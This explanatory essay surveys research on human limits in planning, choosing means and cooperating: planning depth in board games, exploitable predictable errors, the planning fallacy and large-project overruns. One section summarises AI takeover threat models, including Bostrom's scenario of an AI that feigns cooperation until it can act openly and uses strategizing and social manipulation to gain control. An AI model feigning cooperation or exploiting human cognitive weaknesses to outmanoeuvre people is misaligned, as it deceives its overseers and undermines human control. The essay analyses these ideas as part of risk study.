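# Human weaknesses in planning, choosing means and cooperating, and how far they would let a better strategist outmanoeuvre people

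## What counts as a weakness, and what it means to be outmanoeuvred

People plan, choose means and cooperate imperfectly. They look only a few moves ahead. They expect a project to take less time than similar projects took. They chase a sales target long after it has stopped bringing in profit, and they let a shared fishery collapse although every boat owner would gain if they all caught less. Psychologists and economists have studied such failings since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly to understand or correct them. Writers on artificial intelligence later asked how far these failings would let a better strategist defeat people, and how much safer people would be without them.

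A strategic agent is anyone or anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal while considering how others will respond. Examples include a chess player, a firm setting its prices, a military general staff and some computer programs. Whether a human habit counts as a weakness against such an agent depends on the standard used to judge it, and people who study decision-making have long disagreed about that standard.

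### The ideal reasoner

The traditional standard in economics is a person who never errs. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), described this "economic man" as someone with ample knowledge of his situation, stable preferences, and enough skill in computation to find the best option open to him. In the usual mathematical version he gives each possible outcome x a utility u(x), multiplies it by the probability p of that outcome, and picks the option with the largest sum:

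V = Σ p · u(x)

If a person's utility is simply money, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth €5 to them. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the gamble is worth nothing.

By this standard people fail often. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told several hundred people about a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85 per cent of the cabs are Green and 15 per cent are Blue. A witness who gets the colour right four times in five identifies the cab as Blue. How likely is it that the cab really was Blue? Out of 100 cabs the witness would correctly call 12 Blue, and would also call 17 Green ones Blue, so the answer is 12 in 29, or about 41 per cent. The most common answer, and the median one, was 80 per cent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts. (Some critics dispute even the 41 per cent, since it rests on assumptions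 about witnesses that the puzzle leaves unstated.)

The statistician Leonard Savage saw that the standard itself can require wasteful work. To comply fully with the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

### The best that a limited mind can do

Simon proposed building people's limits into the definition of rationality. Bounded rationality means deciding with limited time, memory and computation, and therefore by shortcuts. Later writers call his best-known shortcut satisficing, which means looking at the options in turn and taking the first that is good enough. For example, a man selling his house settles on $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. He would prefer $25,000, but the offers may arrive one at a time, and he may have to accept or refuse each before he sees the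 next. In Simon's 1953 draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the acceptable level rises when good options turn up easily and falls when they do not. Accepting a good enough option can also greatly reduce the search. In two chess positions where sixteen moves of play allowed roughly 10²⁴ legal variations, Simon found that a search aimed only at clearly won positions left fewer than 100 lines to examine.

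The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends simple rules more strongly, arguing that they can be more accurate than elaborate methods as well as take less effort. One of them, take-the-best, guesses which of two cities is larger by checking the most reliable clue first (perhaps whether only one of them has a team in the top football league) and stopping at the first clue that separates the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that across many data sets this rule, and another that merely counts clues, predicted new cases better than linear regression did, particularly when there were few past cases to learn from. The reason is that a flexible method fitted to a small sample fits the sample's chance features along with the real pattern, and both then shape its predictions. A rigid rule misses some of the pattern but is less affected by noise.

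Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, put the idea into a formula. Of all the shortcuts h that a given brain can run, the best one in a given situation is the one that maximises

E[u(result of using h)] − E[cost of the time and mental effort h takes]

where E stands for the average over what might happen. Nobody has to solve this in their head; evolution and learning are supposed to have done most of the work already. The effect of the cost term is easy to see in the simulations of *Pause before action*. When thinking is free, more of it never hurts, though each extra moment adds less. Once thinking has a steadily growing cost, the total benefit reaches a peak and then falls, and a person who carries on past the peak is thinking too much. Many apparent biases then look like sensible economies. Someone who wants to win at least $5, and finds that the second of seven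 gambles always pays more than that, can reasonably take it without reading the other five.

There is decent evidence that people do economise in this way. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) estimated the value of thinking in each position by comparing the moves a chess program chose after a shallow search and after a deep one. Across more than 12 million online games, players spent longer on positions where deeper search improved the move more, and better players showed this tendency more strongly. The finding is about how people divide their thinking time and doesn't show how good their thinking is.

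Describing people as "resource-rational" does not, though, show that their thinking has no weaknesses. Lieder and Griffiths write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they offer the approach as a method for building models rather than as a new standard for grading people. When a model's predictions are wrong, the modeller is meant to revise the assumptions about the task or the mental effort involved and try again. A modeller with enough freedom to revise could make many habits look efficient.

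### Why a rival changes the measure

Neither standard, as described so far, accounts for an opponent who studies the shortcuts a person uses. Thorstad stresses in *Inquiry under bounds* that the same mental process may be fast and accurate in one environment but slow and inaccurate in another. An opponent may deliberately change the environment so that a shortcut fails, which doesn't happen when someone uses a rule of thumb to judge city populations.

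The house seller's fixed price of $15,000 is a reasonable shortcut when he faces a stream of unconnected buyers. But if one buyer who would have paid $25,000 finds out the figure, she can offer $15,000 and he will accept. The shortcut then costs him up to $10,000, even though his reasoning is no worse than before.

Simon had noticed something similar in chess. An attacker cannot calculate everything and will misjudge some positions, so the defender searches for the lines that the attacker "has inaccurately analyzed". If the attacker has studied only one side of the board, the defender may strike on the other. An exploitable error is a mistake regular enough for an opponent to predict and profit from. Both conditions matter, because an opponent may be able to do one without the other.

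Whether a habit puts a player at a disadvantage can depend on the opponent. A child who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, breaks even on average against a playmate who chooses at random. But a playmate who notices the habit can play paper every time, and will on average win half the rounds and lose a quarter, a net gain of one win every four rounds.

The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to its danger. The error in the cab puzzle is 39 percentage points, but it does no harm to someone reading about the accident in a newspaper. On a jury, a lawyer can exploit it by resting a case on one such witness, expecting most jurors to err in the same direction. If their answers were scattered widely on both sides of 41 per cent, some jurors would still be badly wrong, but the lawyer could rely on their errors much less.

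Several famous reasoning errors become less common when the question is reworded, which suggests that people's underlying abilities are better than the errors imply. One experiment used a puzzle of Kahneman and Tversky's in which people judge a detailed description more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. Asking "how frequent?" instead of "how probable?" cut the share who made this error from 77 to 27 per cent. This is one of the better defences of human reasoning, but it is also weaker against a rival who can choose how the question is worded.

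Being predictable is not always a weakness, however. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod held tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better in any single round by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The winning program, tit-for-tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. An opponent can predict it perfectly but gains very little from doing so, because tit-for-tat answers each betrayal with another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it held up remarkably well in later tournaments against much more sophisticated programs, and even a perfectly rational player who faces it must adopt something close to it. Tit-for-tat is protected because the game offers gains to both sides and has many rounds to come. In rock-paper-scissors,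 where one player's win is the other's loss, an opponent who noticed a player copying their last move could win every round.

### Being outmanoeuvred, and the counterfactual test

An opponent outmanoeuvres people when it plans, predicts or coordinates better than they do and so leads them to an outcome they would have rejected. Winning through money or force alone does not count, as when a collector bids more for a painting than anyone else can afford or a mugger threatens someone with a knife. In most real defeats, the stronger side plans better and also has more money, information or allies, so the loser's psychology explains only part of the result.

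The counterfactual test separates the effect of a weakness from the effect of resources such as money, information, time and allies. It estimates how much less likely defeat would be if people lacked the weakness but had the same resources. Mental limits count as weaknesses here even when they are nobody's fault. A player who sees three moves ahead may be using her mind as well as she can, but she will still tend to lose to one who sees five.

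Suppose a woman buys a used car from a dealer's professional negotiator for $11,400 (the figures are invented). She names her budget in the first five minutes, takes the sticker price as a guide to what is fair, and signs at the end of a long afternoon because she has already given up the afternoon. Without these mistakes, but with the same savings and knowledge, she would pay $10,800. If she also knew what the negotiator knows, above all what the dealer paid for the car at auction, she would pay $9,800. If she could also wait a month for a better offer, as the dealer can, she would pay $9,300. Her total disadvantage is $2,100, of which her own mistakes account for $600.

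The split depends partly on the order of the replays. Had she learned the auction price first, the sticker price would have influenced her much less, and some of the $600 would already have disappeared. Some weaknesses do harm mainly because another disadvantage sustains them. The test therefore has to hold resources fixed. Otherwise, one could credit better reasoning with gains that came from better information.

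Flawless reasoning does not make up for missing information either. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not, trade may stop without anyone having made a mistake. Sensible buyers offer only what an average car is worth, so owners of good cars withdraw and the average falls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this case as evidence against the plausible principle that free information can only help the person who gets it. Information can hurt its holder when other people respond to her having it. An owner may find it harder to sell her car if buyers know she has had it inspected, because they wonder why she is selling.

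If a contest ends in a win or a loss instead of a price, removing a weakness helps most when the sides are close. A club chess player who cures one bad habit may start beating his neighbour but still lose every game to a grandmaster. When the gap is very wide, even a serious weakness can score almost nothing on the test, because people would lose even without it.

### Where the question about AI came from

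*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, a Californian research group, gave an early and influential version. Salamon had already argued in a 2010 essay that people rarely act strategically, even towards goals they care about. The 2012 paper listed advantages that a machine might have over a human mind: more computing power, faster internal communication, longer chains of sequential steps, the ability to copy itself and to edit its own workings, easy coordination among copies with the same goals, and better rationality. The last two correspond most directly to human failings in cooperating and choosing means. Most of the others would remain however well people used their brains.

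The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), gave planning more prominence. Katja Grace's reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 8*, list the six "superpowers" that he thought might matter most to an AI seeking control of the world. One was "strategizing", or skill at achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. The others were improving its own intelligence, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. In his takeover scenario, the AI forms a robust long-term plan and pretends to be cooperative until it is ready to act openly.

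Bostrom calls an ability "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Eight billion people who pool their knowledge and act on it are a much harder opponent than the same eight billion working at cross purposes, so a failure to cooperate lowers the threshold even if no individual reasons any worse.

Bostrom also compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. The comparison shows less about planning than it seems to, because gorillas also lack language, writing, tools and armies, which foresight alone would not have given them. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review Grace's notes quote, doubted that greater intelligence brings greater power. He pointed out that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had brought no comparable gain in power, and that a supercomputer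 might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. Other critics hold that better planning brings diminishing returns.

In later versions of the worry, an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes an agent that gains control of crucial resources and institutions once it is better than humans at planning, persuasion and coordination. Sotala argues in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that certain "crucial capabilities" could lead to catastrophe at any point on the way from narrow AI to superintelligence. If so, a machine might not have to outthink civilisation as a whole, and a particular human weakness could matter a good deal if it lies in the one area where the machine is strong.

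## How many steps ahead people plan

A person plans by imagining what would follow from each action she could take now, and then from each action she could take after that. Psychologists and computer scientists draw these possibilities as a tree, with the present situation as the root and each possible action as a branch that splits again at the next choice. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) write in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that searching such a tree has become the main way of modelling how people plan. Planning depth is the number of steps ahead that a person or program considers before acting.

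### Why depth is expensive

With b options at every step, a plan of d steps can take b^d different forms. If b is 10, there are 10 sequences of one step, 100 of two, 1,000 of three and a million of six. Someone who can examine N sequences can therefore look

d = log N / log b

steps ahead. Doubling N adds log 2 / log 10, or about 0.3 of a step. A whole extra step takes ten times the effort, and a machine that examines a million times as many sequences as a person sees only six steps further. In chess, where a player usually has thirty-odd moves to choose from, doubling the effort adds about 0.2 of a step.

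Even an enormous advantage in computing power gives only a modest advantage in depth, which would be reassuring if searchers had to treat all options alike. But a player who can tell at a glance that seven of her ten options are bad has only three to consider at each step, so examining 1,000 sequences takes her six steps ahead instead of three. Without that ability, she would have to examine 1,000 times as many sequences to look six steps ahead.

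### Four-in-a-row

Researchers can't directly observe how a person searches through possible moves, so they write a program that searches in a plausible way and adjust it until its choices resemble the person's. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues did this for four-in-a-row in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). The game is a larger relative of noughts and crosses. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The rules are simple, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions.

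The program first scores the position by counting patterns such as two or three pieces in a line, multiplying each count by a weight, adding a bonus for pieces near the centre, and subtracting the score for the opponent's patterns. This score is quick to compute but only roughly right. To improve on it, the program scores the positions that candidate moves lead to, then extends the line of play that currently seems best for both sides. Suppose black has a move that scores 2.3. The program adds three possible replies by white and finds that one of them lowers the score to 0.3. White would choose that reply, so black's move is now worth only 0.3, and the program then extends whichever line looks best.

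Two more features make the program err as people do. It prunes its search by dropping moves with low scores, which saves effort but sometimes discards a winning sequence. It also overlooks some of the patterns on the board at random before each search, to imitate lapses of attention. The researchers fitted the program to each of 40 people separately, using some of their moves, and it then predicted 41 per cent of the others, far more than chance. It also predicted, less closely, how long people would think and, in a separate group, where they would look.

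The program matched people's choices best at a depth of 4 to 6 moves, counting both players' moves, or two or three of the player's own. That is more than the players reported and more than some earlier studies had found. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn that the later moves in such a plan are much vaguer than the first few. Their program also stops searching at random, often long after its preferred move has stopped changing, whereas people tend to stop when further thought is unlikely to change their minds. With a more sensible stopping rule, the estimated depth is lower.

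Practice increases it. Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions, and their strength rose by 90 Elo points. Elo is a rating scale from chess, on which a player who leads by D points can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 90 points gives about 63 wins in 100. The researchers attributed 36 of the points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention, and subtracted about 7 because the players' weighting of patterns had become slightly worse. (The remaining 15 or so have no explanation.) The margins of error, 11 and 12 points, are too wide to show that attention mattered more than depth, but it clearly mattered a good deal.

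Planning depth grew by about one step over the five sessions, so the extra step was worth roughly 36 points. That raises a player's expected score from 50 games in 100 to 55 against an equal, and from about 1.7 to 2.1 against an opponent 700 points stronger. By the counterfactual test, the step is worth about 13 times as much against the equal.

Planning further ahead does not always improve play. In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. They planned further ahead when they had more time, but did not play better. The fitted program suggests that they also overlooked more of the board at the longest limit, and that this cancelled the benefit.

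People seem to plan fewer steps ahead when a game is new to them. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all of them unfamiliar. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and judged how a game would probably end, without playing it. A program that looked one step ahead and simulated about six quick games explained 81 per cent of the variation in their judgements, out of a possible 82 per cent. A version that searched about five steps ahead explained 65 per cent. The shallow program examined about one five-hundredth as many positions, and people's judgements were still reasonable, generally favouring the side with the advantage. They would be less adequate against an experienced opponent, who could plan several steps further ahead than people by moving the contest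 to something unfamiliar to them.

### Matching depth to the problem

If people always planned to the same depth, an opponent could set every trap one step beyond it. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. Participants traced a path through a grid on their phones and tried to collect every gem within 60 seconds without visiting the same point twice. Heading for the nearest gem each time solves some of the 90 problems but leads to a dead end in others, which can be solved only by planning the next two, five or even eight gems together. The researchers wrote eight programs, which planned from one to eight gems ahead, and compared them with the path each person took before first turning back.

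At each of the eight levels of difficulty, the program that planned just far enough to solve the problem matched people most often. A rule that adapted planning depth to the problem also described people better than any fixed depth did. People still solved fewer of the problems that required more planning, and their choices became more erratic. The analysis covers only the 65 of 160 recruits who tried at least 80 problems, and people that persistent may plan more carefully than most. The experiment also does not explain how people can tell, before solving a problem, that they need to plan five gems ahead.

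Amir, Tyomkin and Hart (2022), in *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, found much less adjustment. They showed each of 915 online workers a board on which one side could force a win within three to five moves, and let them try out moves before answering. An efficient program had to examine 49 moves to solve the easiest board and 97,098 to solve the hardest, about 2,000 times as many. People tried between 21 and 40 moves, and the number had almost no relation to the board's difficulty. Their success rate still fell only by a factor of two or three as the boards got harder.

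Some of these workers may have just wanted to finish quickly. It may also be easier to see that a grid is full of dead ends than that a crowded board contains a five-move win. Russek and colleagues found that chess players thought longer where deeper search helped more, and this tendency was stronger in a measure based only on what the players could know at the time. If people adjust their effort to how hard a problem looks, they are most vulnerable when a situation looks simpler than it is, and an opponent may be able to make it look that way.

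### What people leave out

No one can search a whole tree of possible moves, so it matters which branches people skip. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen, where each move won or lost a known amount. They had to choose sequences of two to eight moves with the highest total. Some routes led through a large loss to a gain of 140. For one group the loss was also 140, and they could always do equally well by another route. For the other groups the loss was 100 or 70, so avoiding it often cost them money.

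Volunteers in all three groups tended to stop thinking about a route once it reached the large loss, and they did so no less when this led to worse results. Forty of the 46 were more likely to stop after a large loss than elsewhere. They could accept a loss early in a short sequence, but often avoided the same loss deeper in a long one. The volunteers weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but this does not fully account for their choices. Even after allowing for it, Huys and colleagues could explain the choices better by assuming that people had stopped thinking ahead.

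This habit fits the description of an exploitable error, although the experiment involved no opponent. A rival who knew about it could leave a good reply open if it began with a painful loss, such as giving up a queen. Chess players learn to look for such sacrifices, so training can probably weaken the habit within a familiar game. It is unclear whether that training would also help in a business dispute.

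Amir and colleagues found that players concentrated on sequences of moves that continued from their own last move, and that those who did so most narrowly were more likely to miss the opponent's winning moves. In simulations, however, this narrow focus beat wider search under most conditions. People would do worse in many games if they gave it up, even though an opponent can use it to predict which moves they are likely to overlook.

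People are fairly good at deciding where to spend a small amount of search. *Approximate planning in spatial search* (Kryven, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which people could pay to uncover the gains and losses along the branches of a tree before choosing a route. They weighed what they might win against the cost of finding out, rather than simply checking whatever lay nearest, and came close to the best possible strategies. Much of their remaining disadvantage against a machine would then come from how little they can search, which better habits can't change much.

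### Grandmasters and chess engines

Even the best chess players do not usually look very far ahead. In the classical studies that Eluchans and colleagues summarise, top players looked between 3.6 and 5.4 moves ahead on average, with a maximum between 6.8 and 9.1. But one study found an average of 13.8 for grandmasters. Researchers have measured depth in several ways, from asking players to think aloud to fitting programs to their moves, which may explain part of the difference.

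Grandmasters make up for limited search by recognising familiar arrangements of pieces, so they know what deserves attention. Search and recognition are hard to separate. In four-in-a-row, better players were also better at reconstructing from memory the patterns that matter for judging a position. Van Opheusden and colleagues think this lets them judge more positions in the same time and so plan deeper.

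Chess programs, known as engines, examine far more positions than any person. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and today's strongest engines are far better (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*). Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, compared 1,200 games between grandmasters with 1,200 between the engines Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero to look for a difference in style as well as strength.

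For every position, they drew a network that linked each piece to the enemy pieces it could capture, the threatened friendly pieces it protected and the contested empty squares it guarded. They defined strategic tension as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these links, which lies between the average and the largest number of links per piece or square. Tension is high when many pieces threaten and protect one another at once, so that a single capture may set off several more.

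Tension peaked higher in the human games but stayed high for longer in the engines' games. Grandmasters often reach the most complicated positions through memorised openings. Once they have to calculate for themselves, they exchange pieces sooner than engines do. Total tension over a game rose steadily with human players' ratings, and was higher when they had more time. It also tended to rise with search depth among versions of Stockfish, though less regularly. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people simplify because they cannot keep track of so much, while engines can put off an immediate gain and keep more options open.

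That explanation is plausible, but tension does not measure foresight. Players who moved at random produced the highest tension, because they missed captures that would have cleared the board. Grandmasters may simplify the position to secure a draw, and both people and engines exchange pieces when they are winning. The games also matched people with people and engines with engines, so they do not show an engine beating a person by keeping the position complicated. That plan would be sensible for the side that calculates better, and the person's natural defence would be to exchange pieces.

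A stronger player need not look further ahead. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row against one another and reconstructed the search trees of 14 models from their written reasoning. The models looked between 1.0 and 3.5 steps ahead on average. This is apparently less than people do, although the researchers read the models' depths from text, while the human figures come from a fitted program. Models that considered more first moves won more often, and greater depth gave no further advantage. When the researchers deleted the deeper look-ahead from the reasoning of three models and let them choose again, their moves hardly changed. The models included DeepSeek-R1 and others from 2025, which newer systems have overtaken, so the depths are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

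### Plans outside games

Board games leave out much of what makes real plans difficult, because the rules are fixed, the goal is clear and both players can see everything on the board. Players don't have to work out what an opponent knows or believes about hidden facts, for example. Even in chess, there is little evidence about long-range planning. Ciancarini and Pareschi sorted 84 recent sets of chess studies and found that most dealt with judging positions and choosing moves, while few examined plans that organise a long series of moves. They add that a strong move is not in itself evidence of a plan.

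There is some evidence that people also plan to a limited depth in more ordinary settings. Kryven and colleagues asked people to search mazes for an exit hidden in one of several rooms, using as few steps as possible. A program that gave less weight to later stages of the search best explained how people departed from the ideal route. Errors in judging numbers and probabilities may also have contributed.

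People who look only five moves ahead in a board game may still be able to plan further ahead in life, because they can divide a long plan into stages. A woman who wants to open a bakery in a year's time, with ten options each month, would face 10¹² possible sequences. In practice she divides the year into stages, perhaps raising money, finding premises, hiring staff and finding customers. If she plans four three-month stages separately, each has 1,000 possible sequences, so she has only 4,000 to consider. This works provided that she chooses sensible stages and that her choices in one do not ruin the next.

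People also plan this way in experiments. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that in tasks like the one with six boxes, people broke long sequences into smaller subtasks. In another task, where people traced a path through disks that scrolled down a screen, they preferred to plan fewer steps or update their plan less often rather than plan less precisely. Someone who plans as far as the next subgoal, acts and then plans again can pursue a distant aim without planning many steps ahead.

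Replanning works best when people still have several options. In the gem experiment, participants tended to pass through points that connected to many other well-connected points, even when a shorter path was available. They may have been protecting themselves against dead ends they could not yet see. A rival can do less damage by surprising people who have kept their options open.

Planning in stages also gives a better strategist an opening, because each stage may look reasonable while the whole series leads somewhere the planner would have refused to go. Suppose a landlord offers the baker a cheap two-year lease, and she decides to think about renewal when the time comes. Two years later she has built her ovens into the premises and her customers know the address, so he can raise the rent by almost as much as it would cost her to move. She could have avoided this by looking one stage further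 before signing, without searching twelve steps ahead, and a friend who had once run a shop could have warned her.

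## Misjudging long projects and abandoning plans

A plan divided into sensible stages can still go wrong because the planner misjudges how long the work will take or fails to follow through. The baker may allow ten weeks for fitting out her shop when the work will take sixteen, or she may know that she should ring the electrician this evening and leave it until tomorrow. A late project may suffer from both faults, but they need different remedies, and an opponent would exploit them in different ways.

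### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, described the first fault and named it the planning fallacy. A person commits it when she expects a task to go better than similar tasks have gone, although she knows how they went. Kahneman and Tversky blamed the kind of evidence planners attend to. A planner who takes what psychologists now call the inside view considers the task's parts, their order and the difficulties she can foresee. If she takes the outside view, she asks how long such tasks usually take.

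The inside view tends to give too short an answer even when every step of the reasoning is sound. The bakery can open on time only if the ovens arrive, the wiring passes inspection, the plasterer stays healthy, and so on. Suppose ten things could each delay the opening, independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them will is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The baker may consider each problem in turn, rightly judge it unlikely, and conclude that she will open on time, but she will open late about two times in three. According to Kahneman and Tversky, people who make an allowance for unforeseen delays usually make it too small because they stay close to their first estimate. The outside view avoids this, and nobody has to guess which delay will occur.

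Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when they would hand them in. Four had still not finished two semesters later. The other 33 took 55.5 days on average, having predicted 33.9. Only 30 per cent met their own prediction. The students also predicted a date assuming everything went as badly as possible, and about half missed that too. The forecasts were still quite informative, since students who predicted a later date generally finished later (the correlation was 0.77). A supervisor who multiplied every forecast by 1.6 would have been about right on average.

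The students seem to have believed their predictions. In a second study, participants who knew that the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, participants were 74 per cent sure of finishing a piece of schoolwork by the time they named, but only 37 per cent did. When other students thought aloud while predicting, an average of 71 per cent of their remarks described how they would do the work, while only 3 per cent mentioned possible problems and 7 per cent past experience. Most could remember a project that had run late, but they tended to blame it on a temporary cause.

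Buehler and colleagues then tried to correct the error. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, which hardly changed their predictions. A second group did the same, but also worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern and described how that might happen. These students predicted about 7 days and took about 7, whereas students without any reminder predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. The exercise removed the bias, but individual predictions were still off by almost two days, and were now too late as often as too early. It also didn't make students finish sooner.

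### Optimism or faulty memory

On this account, people remember well enough how long past tasks took but ignore those memories. The psychologist Michael Roy thinks the memories are often wrong. People seldom time what they do, and they tend to remember a job as shorter than it was, so even someone who carefully consults her memory will allow too little time. Roy (2014) points out in *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* that whatever distorts memories of a task's duration tends to distort predictions in the same way.

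People often overestimate how long a new task will take, then start to underestimate once they have had some practice. Students who had never folded an origami rabbit expected to take 20 minutes to fold three, but took 11. This suggests that people aren't simply optimists, because one would expect optimists to underestimate most when they have no experience to restrain them. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, found that for tasks lasting between 1 and 15 minutes, people tended to overestimate those under two minutes and underestimate longer ones. They made the same errors when remembering the tasks as when predicting them.

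If faulty memory causes these errors, accurate records should reduce them, but the evidence is mixed. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008), in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, told people how long a task had taken, either for themselves or for others, and their predictions improved in all three experiments. Thomas and König (2018), in *Knowledge of Previous Tasks*, found that experience helped but feedback did not. Their students expected to need 16 minutes to format an essay, and took 34. A week later they expected to need 33 minutes for the same essay, and took 30. Other students had built a toy castle in the first week, and their predictions for the essay were as inaccurate as the first group's had initially been. In a further experiment, telling people exactly how long the first task had taken did not change their bias. Both accounts are probably right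 some of the time, since people can forget how long a job took, or remember it and still expect this time to be different.

Experts who do similar work every day and see the results can be nearly free of the bias. Katt, Tawfik and colleagues (2021), in *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room*, compared nine surgeons' estimates with the actual times in 759 operations. The surgeons expected to operate for 56.4 minutes on average and took 55.4. They underestimated the patient's total time in the room, which also depends on other staff, by about 5 per cent, and by 13.5 per cent for procedures longer than two hours. These surgeons knew they were in a study and reviewed their errors as they went along, so others may be less accurate. Even so, their error grew with the length of the job and the number of people involved, which matters because a defence against a serious opponent would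 usually be long and involve many people.

### Large projects

Alexander Budzier of Oxford's Saïd Business School has collected records of more than 22,000 projects in 126 countries. About half came in on budget or better, according to the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026). Only 8 per cent were on budget and on time, and only 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits.

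Many projects would fail this triple test even if all the forecasts were fair. A project with an even chance of meeting each of three unrelated targets has a one in eight chance, or 12.5 per cent, of meeting them all. The real figure is 25 times lower, which is hard to explain by bad luck. But the result for budgets alone is what fair forecasts would give. The problem with budgets is the size of the overruns, which are larger than the savings because a project can cost three times its forecast but can't cost less than nothing. Among 620 Norwegian road projects in the 1990s, the median overrun was 2 per cent and the average was 8 per cent.

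A project can also miss its forecast and still be worth the money. The planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to open it in 1963 for $7 million. A smaller version opened in 1973 for $102 million, and has since brought the city fame and a great deal of business. If the planners had foreseen the real cost, they might never have started. By contrast, Budzier describes a German supermarket company that spent half a billion euros on an accounting system. It went live on time and won awards, but did not suit the business, and a new chief executive scrapped it fifteen months later.

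Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, makes a general argument about whether projects with large forecast errors are still worth building. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish specialist in very large projects, has built up the biggest collection of project records. In a sample of 1,603 projects from it, the average one cost 43 per cent more than forecast and brought 17 per cent less benefit in its first year. Flyvbjerg has suggested that errors on this scale lead governments to build things they should not. Together, the errors reduce the ratio of benefits to costs to 0.83 / 1.43, or 58 per cent of what planners expected. A project that promised €3 of benefits for every €1 of cost would still return €1.74, while one that promised €1.50 would return only 87 cents.

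The published data give the size of the errors but not the value of the projects, so they don't show which case is more common. Välilä simulated 1,000 versions of the average project under a range of assumptions, and 87.5 per cent were worth building. For the type of project with the worst forecasts, the figure was 51 per cent. These results depend heavily on the assumption that a project's expected benefits in one year are 10 to 50 per cent of its construction cost, and they leave out running costs. The argument against inferring waste from forecast errors doesn't depend on these results.

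Some public builders forecast quite well. Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, examined all 138 major road schemes that England's highways agency completed between 2001 and 2016. The typical overrun was 2.4 per cent, and the total saved on schemes that cost less than forecast exceeded the total overspent on those that cost more. Of the schemes with available figures, 93 per cent had benefits at least equal to their costs. Chapman complains that outsiders can't check Flyvbjerg's records, whereas anyone can check the agency's. However, the agency evaluated its own schemes, and most of the benefits were still forecasts at the time. Road building is also familiar work, and a country preparing for a new kind of threat would have less experience to draw on.

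### Honest mistakes and low bids

People disagree about how many of these errors are honest mistakes. A contractor who wants the work, or a minister who wants the bridge, has a reason to give a low estimate. In a 2021 article summarised by the blog Conversable Economist, Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester list "strategic misrepresentation" alongside overconfidence and the planning fallacy as causes of overruns. They want governments to reward accurate forecasters and punish inaccurate ones, even with lawsuits in serious cases. Such penalties would make little sense if all the errors were innocent and unavoidable.

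The student theses ran late even though nobody was bidding for a contract, so overruns do not require deceit. Choosing the lowest bid can also cause overruns, even when the estimates are honest and unbiased. Suppose a tunnel will cost €100 million, and five firms honestly estimate €80, €90, €100, €110 and €120 million. Their average is right, but the cheapest firm wins and overruns by 25 per cent. Large projects probably involve deceit, bias and selection of the lowest bid, and we cannot tell from the overruns alone how much each contributes.

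The distinction matters here because a contractor who bids low on purpose is outmanoeuvring the government, not planning badly. He has predicted that the government will believe him and keep paying once the tunnel is half dug. Better forecasting by the contractor would not help the government, which needs its own estimate of what tunnels cost.

### Forecasting from similar projects

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. The planner finds a group of similar past projects, looks up how they turned out, and corrects her own estimate accordingly. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, the size of the correction depends on how well such estimates have predicted results before. If m is the average for the group, g is the planner's own guess and r measures how reliable such guesses are, from 0 to 1, the corrected forecast is

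m + r(g − m)

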